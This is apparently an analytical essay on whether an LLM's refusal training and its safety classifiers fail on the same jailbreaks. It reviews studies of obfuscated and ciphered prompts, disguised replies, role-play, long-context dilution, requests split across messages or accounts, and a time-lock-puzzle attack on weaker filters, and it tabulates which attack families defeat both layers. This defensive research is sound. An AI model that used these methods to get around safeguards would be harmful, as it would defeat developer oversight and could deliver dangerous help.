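Suppose the developer's rules ban recipes for mustard but don't cover recipes for a salad dressing that is nine parts mustard. A model and a classifier that have learned the rules perfectly will allow the dressing recipe, and so will any additional safeguard trained on the same rules.

A gap in the rules that both layers share sets a minimum joint miss rate. Suppose 2% of harmful attempts fall outside the rules and both layers miss all of them. Of the rest, refusals miss 30% and the classifier misses 5%, independently. About 3.5% of all attempts then get past both layers, and adding more layers based on the same rules can't bring that below 2%. A tester who draws test questions from those rules will measure a joint miss rate of 1.5% and won't find the gap.

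Anthropic's tests can't reveal a harm that the classifiers' constitution fails to cover, because both the constitution and the questions that red-teamers tried to get answered concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tests are a sensible way to check whether the classifiers work as intended. But to find a harm missing from the constitution, somebody would have to list harms without looking at it first.

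Refusal training usually covers many subjects, while these classifiers cover one group of weapons. The classifiers may therefore miss nearly all harmful requests about other subjects, which leaves refusal as the only protection. This gap comes from the classifiers' intended scope rather than from correlated failures. Adding up a developer's layers overstates the protection against any harm that some of them don't cover.

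### Two ways that safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) is an early and still influential account of why jailbreaks work, based on a study of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. Those models are long out of date, but the paper's two explanations still help compare a model with a classifier.

The first cause is *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a jailbreak can make these aims conflict. In the mustard story, a faithful scene in the old cook's kitchen needs ingredients and quantities, and refusing to give them would mean abandoning a story the model has been trained to write well.

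The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*. A model's initial training covers a far wider range of text than its safety training, so the model can understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse, such as an unusual encoding. This weakness can grow as models improve, because better models can read and usefully answer requests in more of these forms.

A classifier doesn't have to help the user, so competing objectives should mostly not affect it. A plea to stay in character creates no conflict between helpfulness and safety for the classifier. But the classifier also has to limit false refusals, which brings back some of the conflict. A role-play prompt that makes a harmful request look enough like ordinary traffic may get past both the model and the classifier.

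Mismatched generalisation can affect classifiers as much as models, since a classifier also learns from a limited set of examples. It may affect classifiers more, because developers choose small ones to save computation. A large model may be able to decode text that its smaller classifier can't decode and therefore can't flag. Wei and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

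Later results fit this argument. *DecipherGuard* (2025) tested a guard that deciphers a prompt before scoring it. The guard blocked 94% of 18,790 jailbreak prompts, 36% to 65% more than existing guards, and substantially outperformed the best of them on obfuscated prompts. Cunningham and colleagues also found that attackers could get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by splitting up a request or disguising the reply.

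If this is right, the classifier should catch many of the role-play prompts that get past the model's refusals, while prompts in unfamiliar encodings that get past one layer should tend to get past the other too. Attacking each layer separately would test this prediction.

A single φ for a mixed set of attacks might not show the difference. Suppose half the attempts use role-play and half use encodings, and the refusals miss 80% of both. The classifier misses 5% of the role-play prompts and 50% of the encoded ones, and within each group the two layers fail independently. Over the whole set φ is exactly zero, because the refusals miss both types at the same rate. Yet 40% of the encoded prompts get past both layers, compared with 4% of the role-play prompts. An attacker who notices this will use only encodings. Testing the prediction therefore requires measuring the classifier's miss rate for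 each type of attack among the prompts that got past the refusals.

In the 2026 version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than those that use a cipher. This seems to be the opposite of the pattern above, but both models in each of their pairs were chat models that had learned to be helpful, so a persona could work on either.

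A chat model that can't read a cipher gives a useless answer, which counts as a failed jailbreak, but a classifier that can't read it finds nothing harmful in the text and lets it through. So a cipher that works on one chat model but not on another might still get past the second model if a developer had turned that model into a classifier.

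## How obfuscation, role-play and long contexts act on each layer

Which text a classifier reads largely determines whether it catches role-play better than encodings, the pattern Wei and colleagues' account would suggest. An attacker who disguises only the prompt can fool an input classifier, but still has to get the harmful reply past any classifier that reads replies.

### Obfuscated requests and replies

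An attacker can obfuscate a harmful request by putting it into a cipher, an obscure alphabet or a riddle, which the guarded model may be able to decode even when an input classifier can't. According to *AttackEval* (2026), a study of prompt injection, decoding all input before checking it takes a lot of computation and often goes wrong, while blocking all heavily encoded text would stop many harmless requests.

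A classifier can recognise a cipher without decoding it. Cunningham and colleagues train their input classifiers to block text that looks like certain ciphers.

If the model replies in plain language, an output classifier can catch the reply even if the prompt was disguised. Attackers therefore ask for a disguised reply as well. A capable output classifier may be able to read some disguises, such as a standard encoding, without the prompt. Other disguises use a key in the prompt to replace sensitive words with innocent ones. In the mustard case, the reply might explain how to make "sunshine" from "gravel" and "rain", which would look like nonsense to an output classifier because it doesn't see the key. An exchange classifier also sees the prompt, so it has the key, but it may still fail if it can't apply the key as well as the model can.

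Obfuscation defeats both layers when the model can decode the request, the classifier can't, and the reply is disguised too. It is hard to say how often that happens, because recent tests give conflicting results on how well obfuscation works even against the model alone.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested two Claude models with nearly 47,000 prompts each, using fixed disguises. These were mostly encodings and split-up text, but included some stock role-play templates. A prompt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful. The success rate was 0.17% for Opus 4.8 and 0.04% for Fable 5. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), three simple distortions succeeded only 1.3% of the time on average against five open models with 2 to 14 billion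 parameters, though one distortion reached 9% on one model.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports contrary results. Obfuscation got harmful answers from all seven models in that study, while direct requests got none from four of them. Possibly, weak models can't decode the request and well-trained models decode it and refuse, which leaves the models in between most exposed, but none of these studies tests this. Differences in grading could also explain much of the disagreement. When *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* replaced a rule-based grader with one that judged the content of replies, the overall attack success rate against one model fell from 40.8% to 18.4%.

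The low rates for Claude are good evidence that well-known encodings no longer work on it by themselves. Franco didn't separate refusals from classifier blocks, so we can't tell which layer stopped the attacks. The rates are also weak evidence about whether a newly invented disguise would work.

### A theoretical limit on filters weaker than the model

A developer could close the decoding gap by making the classifier as capable as the model, but checking each request would then take about as much computation as answering it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that uses less computation is sometimes not enough. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

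The proof uses a *time-lock puzzle*, which takes a set amount of computing time to solve but which its maker can solve quickly. The standard version starts with a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. The solver takes a number *r*, squares it *t* times and keeps only the remainder after division by *n* each time, to get

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*.

With *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and ten squarings, the remainders are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip nearly all of this work. The exponent, 2^10 = 1,024, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. When *n* has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a practical way to find its prime factors with ordinary computers. The proof assumes that a solver who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, however many machines are available.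 A large quantum computer would break this version of the puzzle, but researchers have since built others that may withstand one.

The attacker in the proof encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Language models normally use random digits to choose each token, so the attacker has a model write an ordinary-looking prompt with these digits instead. The guarded model works backwards from the prompt to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one, so it must either let the attack through or block harmless prompts about as often as harmful ones.

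Ball and colleagues also prove stronger results for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, a filter that can't break standard encryption can fail even if it runs longer than the model.

They also have a theorem about output filters, but it applies where harm is hard to compute. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harmful replies are easy to recognise. A weapons recipe in plain words is closer to that case. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of clients.

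These results are existence proofs, which is their main practical limit. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, since they built it to find hidden requests and carry them out. They answer that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real attacks, and cite the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can exploit the gap in computing power in unmodified commercial chat systems, and that guard models able to overcome the gap by reasoning took 3 to 70 times as long.

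The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on a small input classifier alone, but it doesn't show that refusals and classifiers fail together. The model in the proof is built to obey, whereas a real model may decode a harmful request and still refuse it. The theorem also concerns filters outside the model. An activation probe reads what the model computes after any decoding, so it doesn't obviously face the same limit, although the Vicuna result shows that probes can fail for other reasons.

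### The jailbreak tax

A disguise that gets a question past every layer can still make the answer worse, a loss of quality called the *jailbreak tax*. The model has to decode the question, work out the answer and often encode it again, and it can make mistakes at each step.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but this fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply. Since guessing would score 25%, the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second about half. Cunningham and colleagues were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

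*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, supports that worry. It tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, on five Claude models. The models answered harmless multiple-choice questions, mainly in biology, as a stand-in for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7% (7.1 points).

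Jailbreaks reduced performance more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over the models, the relative loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which needs the most reasoning, and 12.0% on the questions that depend most on recall. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. A jailbroken model may therefore be almost as good as before at supplying a fact, but it may still be much worse at helping someone through a long project.

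Better decoding seems to be a major reason the tax shrinks. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. One of Anthropic's classifiers is a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model may read ciphers that the classifier guarding it can't, and also answer them better.

But that classifier might learn to block ciphers it can't decode. Zhu and colleagues tested the 28 jailbreaks against a real one, Anthropic's latest deployed exchange classifier, by combining each jailbreak with 25 harmful biology prompts and running the prompts and the models' replies through it. Most jailbreaks almost never evaded it. Some complex ciphers evaded it 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the model's capability by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search for text that the classifier scores as harmless, evaded it 92% to 100% of the time and reduced capability by less than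 5%.

These evasion rates are not attack success rates, because an exchange in which the model refused could also pass the classifier. The sample is also small (92% is 23 of 25 prompts). Even so, the results show that the 7.7% is an average over jailbreaks that mostly no longer work. Among those that get past the classifier, the tax is still high for complex ciphers and close to zero for the automated search. Pushing the search further against the classifier didn't raise the tax.

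Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax, the drop in a model's performance under a jailbreak, when arguing that a model is safe to release. That advice seems right, even though they tested only one company's models. The tax makes some attacks less useful, but a capable attacker can choose one that avoids it.

### Role-play and persuasion

A role-play prompt leaves the harmful request in readable language but wraps it in a story, a hypothetical or a professional pretext that the guarded model may go along with. The input classifier isn't playing a role, but it can still take the pretext as a sign that the request is harmless. An output classifier doesn't receive the pretext. If the reply is a story in which an old cook tells her niece the exact quantities for making mustard gas, it still contains the recipe. An exchange classifier receives both the recipe and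 the pretext, and the pretext could lower its harm score.

Some replies to persuasive prompts begin as refusals. Franco read a sample of confirmed jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or educational language, and then supplied what the user asked for. A check of only the opening would count these replies as refusals, but an output classifier that processes the whole reply might catch them.

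Even when a classifier can read a reply, the harm may not be obvious. One of the replies in that sample declined to help with emotional abuse and then listed the tactics as things "to recognise". A guide for victims might contain much the same list, so a classifier that blocks the reply will probably block the guide too. Role-play is therefore most likely to defeat both layers on subjects where harmful and legitimate answers look alike. Fable 5.1's worst result was on psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded. Fewer legitimate answers resemble detailed instructions for making a weapon.

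Tests of guard models mostly support the idea that classifiers catch role-play more easily than unfamiliar forms of text. *SoK* (2025), a survey that also ran its own benchmark, placed guard models in front of Llama 3 8B. One test used 1,000 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. Zhu and colleagues report that personas dominate such collections. GuardReasoner, reading only the prompts, let through 0.9% of them, WildGuard let through 3.3%, and the original Llama Guard from 2023 let through 56%. On harmful requests in Bengali, which safety training covers thinly, the same guards let through 35%, 80% and 95%, respectively.

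Those prompts were fixed. A guard that does well against one style of persuasion can do much worse against another. Alotaibi and Ahmed first attacked Vicuna by searching for effective combinations of fluent framing sentences. This succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model and 3% of the time with a guard model in place. They then used a second language model that rewrites its own prompts, which succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard with a thirtieth of the search budget.

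Persuasion also still works on some of the strongest models. Franco compared a single persuasive rewording with a search that tries many versions and builds on the promising ones:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Prompts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

The newest model did worst, although Franco used a newer attacker model against it, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Among prompts that got a reply (last row), the adaptive search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 (10.1%) and Fable 5 (9.7%). Fable 5's advantage against the search therefore comes mostly from returning empty replies more often. An empty reply could be a refusal or a classifier block, and these figures don't distinguish the two. Against persuasion, however, Fable 5 remained far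 ahead even among the prompts it answered.

### Long contexts

Long prompts became a well-known problem in 2024, when researchers at Anthropic described *many-shot jailbreaking*. The attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model tends to continue the pattern.

Harmless text can weaken a model's safeguards too. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) tested written safety instructions by inserting varying amounts of text from old books between the instructions and a jailbreak. The instructions helped when the inserted text was short, but when it was long enough, the model did worse than with no instructions. Defences that acted on the model's activations at every token stayed effective, which suggests that the instructions failed because of their distance from the attack.

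Classifiers have a related problem. When harmless sentences surround a harmful one, language models become more likely to overlook it, as *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found for toxic and hateful language. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, measured the effect on 15 guard models, counting strict and lenient settings separately. They placed short harmful texts inside passages from Wikipedia and increased the total length from about 250 words to about 32,000. The share of harmful texts that the guards caught fell by 50 percentage points on average:

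| Guard model | Caught at 250 words | Caught at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 86% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | 88% | 33% |
| PolyGuard | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard | 84% | 69% |

Filler from real chatbot conversations had a similar effect. On average, six of the guards caught 69% of harmful texts at the shortest length and 27% at the longest.

To separate the effects of length and dilution, Chen and colleagues made a second set in which copies of the harmful text filled the whole length. Detection fell from 85% to 68% on this set, but from 76% to 25% when the filler was harmless, so most of the drop came from dilution. Inside the guards, the verdict's attention to the harmful passage (roughly, how much the passage influenced the verdict) fell by a factor of three to five.

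Many-shot prompts dilute the harm much less, since the examples are harmful as well. Of six guards tested, Qwen3Guard caught all of these prompts and PolyGuard nearly all. But YuFeng-XGuard caught only 11%, because 88% of its outputs weren't valid verdicts. Chen and colleagues say the examples in the prompt hijacked its output. This is an unusually clear shared failure, because the same pattern of examples that can keep a chat model from refusing also kept this guard from returning a verdict. A developer can limit the damage by treating a missing verdict as a block, but this would also block more long, harmless inputs.

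Sometimes the harmful passage never reaches the classifier. Most guard models can read only 1,024 or 2,048 tokens at once, according to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), while a user can paste in a whole document. If the system cuts off the beginning or end of the input, an attacker can put the request in the part that the guard doesn't see. Checking the input in overlapping windows covers all of it but takes more computation. With windows of 4,096 tokens that each start 2,048 tokens after the last, an input of 10,000 tokens needs about four checks.

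Checking long inputs in short sections also reduces dilution. When Chen and colleagues had the six guards do this and block an input if any section looked harmful, average detection rose from 74% to 100% on many-shot prompts and from 65% to 81% on prompts that bury a harmful instruction in harmless text.

The same long prompt can therefore weaken both the model's safeguards and an input classifier. An output classifier should be less affected because it doesn't read the prompt, so a long prompt can't dilute a short harmful reply. An exchange classifier reads both, which helps it understand a disguised reply, but a very long prompt may hide an openly harmful one. Guards that checked replies together with their prompts caught 84% of harmful replies that made up at least half the text, but only 34% of those that made up less than 0.5%. Long replies are also a problem for an exchange classifier.

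### Split requests

An attacker can also split a request into parts that each look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that fits in one prompt, where the parts are scattered through a longer harmless text and the model reassembles them. The input classifier reads all the parts but may not connect them. The model often reassembles the request in its reply, so a classifier that reads replies may still detect it, unless the attacker has also asked the model to disguise the reply. An exchange classifier can connect the reply with the parts in the prompt.

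Splitting a request across several messages makes it harder to stop. Suppose a model is not allowed to give out a mustard recipe, and a user asks in separate messages how to grind mustard seeds, what vinegar does to ground seeds, and how cooks balance sharpness with sweetness. Each question is reasonable to answer on its own, so neither the model nor a classifier that checks each message separately makes a mistake by letting it through. A test that labels individual messages would record no misses, even though the user ends up with the recipe. To count this as a failure, testers have to treat the whole conversation as one attempt.

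Giving a guard the whole conversation doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *SoK* tested an attack that adapts each new message to the conversation so far. Without a guard, it succeeded against Llama 3 8B on 91% of 100 harmful requests. Adding a guard usually left the success rate above 90%, even when the guard could read earlier messages, and the best defence only lowered it to 64%. Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, so the absolute rates probably overstate the risk for current commercial systems. If an attacker spreads the questions over several accounts, a safeguard that sees only one conversation doesn't have enough information to catch the attack.

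### Which attacks defeat both layers

| Attack | Guarded model | Input classifier | Output classifier | Exchange classifier | Effect on failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated prompt, plain reply | Decodes the request but may not refuse it | May be unable to decode it | Can read the harmful reply | Can read the harmful reply | Separates them if a classifier reads replies |
| Obfuscated prompt and reply | As above | As above | May find the reply harmless or unreadable | Has the key but may be unable to use it | Joins them |
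| Role-play or persuasion | Accepts the pretext | Reads a plain request but may accept the pretext | Reads a plain reply, which may resemble legitimate text | Reads the reply and the pretext | Mostly separates them |
| Long context | Refusals may weaken | May overlook the request or never receive it | Misses less if the reply is short | May overlook harm in a long prompt or reply | Joins them, least so for output classifiers |
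| Request split within one prompt | Reassembles and answers it | May not connect the pieces | Can read the reply unless it is disguised | Can connect the reply to the pieces | Separates them if the reply is readable |
| Request split across messages | Answers harmless-looking parts | Reads harmless-looking parts | Reads harmless-looking parts | Needs the whole conversation and may still miss the pattern | Joins them |

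The last column is a judgement, because most of the evidence comes from tests of one layer at a time. The benchmark in *SoK* allows a rough check. For three fixed sets of prompts, it reports how often Llama 3 8B gave a harmful answer with no guard, how often a guard let the prompts through, and how often the two together produced a harmful answer. Dividing the joint rate by the rate without a guard gives the guard's miss rate on the prompts that defeated the model:

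| Prompts | Harmful answers without a guard | WildGuard's miss rate: all prompts | WildGuard's miss rate: prompts that defeated the model | GuardReasoner's miss rate: all prompts | GuardReasoner's miss rate: prompts that defeated the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared online | 7.8% | 3% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| In Bengali | 4.4% | 80% | 100% | 35% | 64% |
| Split across messages | 22.7% | 76% | 66% | 74% | 63% |

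The guards stopped nearly all the prompts shared online that the model failed to refuse. This is the strongest evidence here that the second layer adds a lot against role-play. Both guards did worse on the Bengali requests that the model failed to refuse than on the other Bengali requests, as one would expect if an unfamiliar form of text weakens both layers. But the model failed to refuse only 14 Bengali requests, so the percentages are unreliable.

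The split requests show that layers can fail together often even when φ is low, if each of them is weak against the attack. The guards missed a slightly smaller share of the successful attacks than of the whole set, so φ is a little below zero and joint failures were slightly rarer than they would be if the layers failed independently. Yet about two-thirds of the successful attacks still got past a guard that read only the prompts, and about 47% got past GuardReasoner when it also read the replies.

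Attackers can also combine families. If a role-play prompt gets past the model's refusals, an output classifier may still catch the reply, so the attacker can also ask for the reply in disguised form. Both layers can then miss the attack, though the disguise may bring back some of the jailbreak tax. An attacker facing a strong exchange classifier might instead add enough harmless text to dilute the harmful content. Testing each family separately can therefore make the layers look more complementary than they are against an attacker who combines families.

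## Measuring whether two safeguards fail together

Finding out whether two safeguards miss the same attacks requires attacking both and comparing the failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed, whose preprint first appeared in August 2026, write that nobody had done this for any pair of safeguards around a language model. They say this is because "failing together" can mean three different things, and people easily mistake a measurement of one for a measurement of another.

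### Same goal, same prompt, whole stack

Suppose testers try to get ten banned sauce recipes out of a system with two layers, the model's own refusals and an input classifier. They attack each layer separately and adjust their prompts to it. Prompts written as stories get five of the recipes past the refusals, and prompts written in cipher get the same five past the classifier. The *goal overlap* is complete, with a φ of 1. But if the classifier blocks all five stories and the model refuses all five ciphers, none of these prompts gets a recipe out when both layers are running.

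To measure *prompt overlap*, which is used in the joint-failure formula, the testers give every prompt to both layers and count those that both miss. The prompt overlap here is zero, but that guarantees little about the whole system, because an attacker who faces both layers will write new prompts, perhaps a story with dialogue in cipher.

So the testers attack the *assembled stack* and get a recipe in four of ten attempts. Developers need this figure most, but it doesn't show why the other six attempts failed. The classifier may have stopped all six without help from the refusals. The figure also applies only to the arrangement of layers tested, since some layers change the input that the next one receives.

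Alotaibi and Ahmed call the three quantities behavior-level co-vulnerability, prompt-level co-failure and assembled-stack residual. They acknowledge that they confused the first two in an earlier version of their study, where they measured goal overlap and described it as safeguards failing on the same inputs.

### Seven safeguards and two attacks

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and then did the same with Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model of the same size and year that refuses far more readily. They chose Vicuna, the weaker model, as the main target because a safeguard that never fails leaves no failures to compare. The attacks covered 100 harmful goals from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They ran each attack three times with different random choices, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard.

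The genetic search recombines fluent framing sentences. In the rewriting attack, a second language model revises its own prompt based on the target's reply. Both attacks adapt to the safeguard in place. The genetic search evaluates a median of 720 candidate prompts per goal, and the rewriting attack evaluates 24.

| Safeguard added to Vicuna | How it works | Success of genetic search | Success of rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
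|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vicuna's own refusals only | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | A language model checks the prompt and the reply | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs four copies of the prompt with some characters changed and follows the majority | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with very improbable text | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations midway through the model | 73% | 21% | 26% |
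| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens, without using a model | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the model | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes refusal more likely | 75% | 7% | 39% |

Vicuna can refuse in every row of this table, including the first.

The guard model provides nearly all the protection against the genetic search, but the rewriting attack gets past it far more often. The guard flags the framing sentences assembled by the genetic search as a jailbreak, whereas the rewriting attack uses a second language model to turn the request itself into something the guard classifies as harmless. The guard adds very little against the rewriting attack, since 81% of attempts fail with it and 78% fail without it, although Alotaibi and Ahmed cite the 81% as evidence that it isn't useless.

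The refusal-priming prompt has the opposite pattern. It does nothing against the genetic search but cuts the rewriting attack's success rate from 22% to 7%. This weakly suggests that stronger refusals and a guard model could fail under different attacks, which is what a developer wants from two layers. However, the researchers attacked the two safeguards separately and report no result for the pair on its own. A rewriting attack with a larger budget might also get past the priming prompt.

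A filter that looks effective against one attack can look useless against another. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt containing an optimised string of odd text but none of the 100 fluent prompts.

### How much two attacks agree with no safeguard present

For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, φ for goal overlap under the genetic search ranges from 0.49 to 0.65. The earlier version of the study found values of 0.30 to 0.75 in fifteen such pairs and concluded that layered safeguards don't fail independently. The current version adds a control that changes how to interpret these values. The researchers ran the search three times against Vicuna with no added safeguard and compared which goals each run achieved. The φ between pairs of runs averaged 0.62.

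The two runs agree because some goals are easy to achieve against Vicuna and others are hard. Each run succeeds on about 74% of the goals. If success didn't depend on the goal, both runs would succeed on 55% of them, but at a φ of 0.62 they both succeed on about 67%. One run succeeds on nine in ten of the goals the other achieves, but on less than three in ten of those the other fails.

Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore also show a φ of about 0.62. A pair's φ has to exceed this baseline to be evidence that the two safeguards share a weakness. Five of the 21 pairs exceed it, by at most 0.026. The three estimates behind the baseline (0.66, 0.64 and 0.56) differ by more than that, and the typical 95% interval for a single pair is 0.34 wide, so no pair clearly exceeds the baseline. The result is the same for the rewriting attack, where the baseline is 0.30 and one pair exceeds it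 by 0.03.

This means the experiment can't attribute the overlap to any particular combination of safeguards. The safeguards still aren't independent, since 0.6 is far from zero.

Even three runs are barely enough. Alotaibi and Ahmed would have reported a clean confirmation if they had stopped after two. On Vicuna, no pair was above the baseline after two runs, but the third run lowered the baseline and left five pairs above it. On Llama-2, no pair exceeded the baseline of 0.50 after two runs, and the third run lowered it to 0.30.

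They also estimated the effect of difficulty directly, with a model in which the log-odds that an attack on safeguard *d* achieves goal *i* are

α*d* + *u*ᵢ.

The first term depends only on the safeguard and the second only on the goal. The values of *u* follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, fitted at 2.73. In this kind of model, the goal accounts for σ²/(σ² + π²/3), or 69%, of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds. The model has no term for a weakness that two safeguards share, so any correlation it predicts comes from difficulty. Difficulty alone predicts an average φ of 0.49 for the fifteen pairs, 83% of the observed 0.585.

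A second method controls for how often each goal succeeded against Vicuna without added safeguards. This lowers the average φ from 0.585 to 0.17, so adjusting for difficulty removes 71% of the association. On Llama-2, the same adjustment lowers it from 0.285 to 0.187, a reduction of only 34%. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that the share of the association explained by difficulty depends on the target. Some of the difference may also be measurement error. The search succeeds on only about 15 goals in 100 against Llama-2, so three runs measure difficulty only roughly, and adjusting for a rough measure removes less correlation than adjusting for a good one.

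### Why the guard model's φ is close to zero

The six pairs that include the guard model have a φ of 0.01 to 0.11, mostly because the guard rarely fails, so these low values are weak evidence of near-independence. The genetic search got past the guard on about three goals per run. With miss rates of 3% and 72%, as for the guard model and the likelihood filter, φ cannot exceed 0.11.

That pair's measured φ is 0.11, which is the maximum. It is close to zero even though the published figures imply that all nine times the search got a goal past the guard model over the three runs, it also got that goal past the likelihood filter in the same run.

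A single goal can also shift these values. In one run, three goals got past the guard. If another safeguard fails on all three, φ is about 0.10, but if it fails on only two, φ is about −0.02. A developer with an effective classifier will always have this problem, because a better classifier leaves fewer failures to compare. Alotaibi and Ahmed concede that their method is informative only where safeguards are weak, and they don't have a solution.

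### The same prompts against every safeguard

To measure prompt overlap, the researchers took the final prompts from one run of each of the eight searches (seven against the safeguards and one against Vicuna alone) and tested all 800 on every safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of exactly 1 on these prompts because neither blocked any of them, so the user gets whatever Vicuna would have written without a safeguard. The token-anomaly filter blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. These four safeguards hardly acted, but without a comparison with the undefended model, they would seem to share a major weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in every such test.

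The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and let through 14, or 1.8%. The published rates imply that Vicuna alone gave a harmful answer to 588 of the prompts, and that the guard let through 11 of those, or 1.9%. A prompt that got past Vicuna's refusals was therefore hardly more likely than the average prompt to get past the guard, as one would expect if the two layers failed independently. This result is encouraging but fragile, because it depends on 14 prompts, all from the attack that the guard handles well, and 700 of the 800 came from searches that weren't designed to get past the guard.

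On Llama-2, choosing between the middle-layer probe and the token-anomaly filter by block rate would have favored the less useful safeguard. The probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but attacks succeeded on almost the same prompts as with no safeguard (φ = 0.965), because most of what it blocked would have failed anyway. The filter blocked only 295, but its φ with the undefended model was 0.52, so it must have stopped many prompts that would have worked.

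Comparing failure rates can mislead when each safeguard faces different prompts, as happened with the perturbation aggregator. The genetic search succeeded against Llama-2 on 15% of attempts with no safeguard and on 50% with the aggregator. The search against the aggregator had found stronger prompts, so the higher rate doesn't show that the aggregator helped the attacker. On those stronger prompts, Llama-2 alone failed 42% of the time and the aggregator 53%, a difference that could be chance.

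### Attacking the assembled stack

Correlations between pairs of safeguards can't predict what a stack of three or more lets through, even when all of them run on the same inputs. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) argues that the gain from combining several models' answers is limited by how often all the models are wrong together, a rate that the average pairwise correlation doesn't determine.

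Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three safeguards all fail together. Suppose attacks come in four equally common types, and an attack gets through only if it defeats all three safeguards. In one stack, one type defeats no safeguards and each of the other three defeats a different pair. In another stack, three types each defeat a different single safeguard and the fourth defeats all three. In both stacks, every safeguard misses half of the attacks, and the correlation φ between failures is zero for every pair. But the first stack stops every attack, while the second lets a quarter through.

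Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked the stacks themselves. They compared the results with a prediction from the separate runs, namely the share of goals on which every member of the stack had failed when the search attacked it alone:

| Stack around Vicuna | Predicted from separate runs | Best single layer | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
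| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-layer stack let through 57.3% of attempts and its best layer alone let through 64.7%, so adding the other five layers lowered the rate by 7.4 percentage points. The seven-layer stack's result was indistinguishable from the guard model's alone. On Llama-2, the seven-layer stack let through none of 300 attempts, while the six-layer stack let through 6.3% and its best layer alone let through 5.3%.

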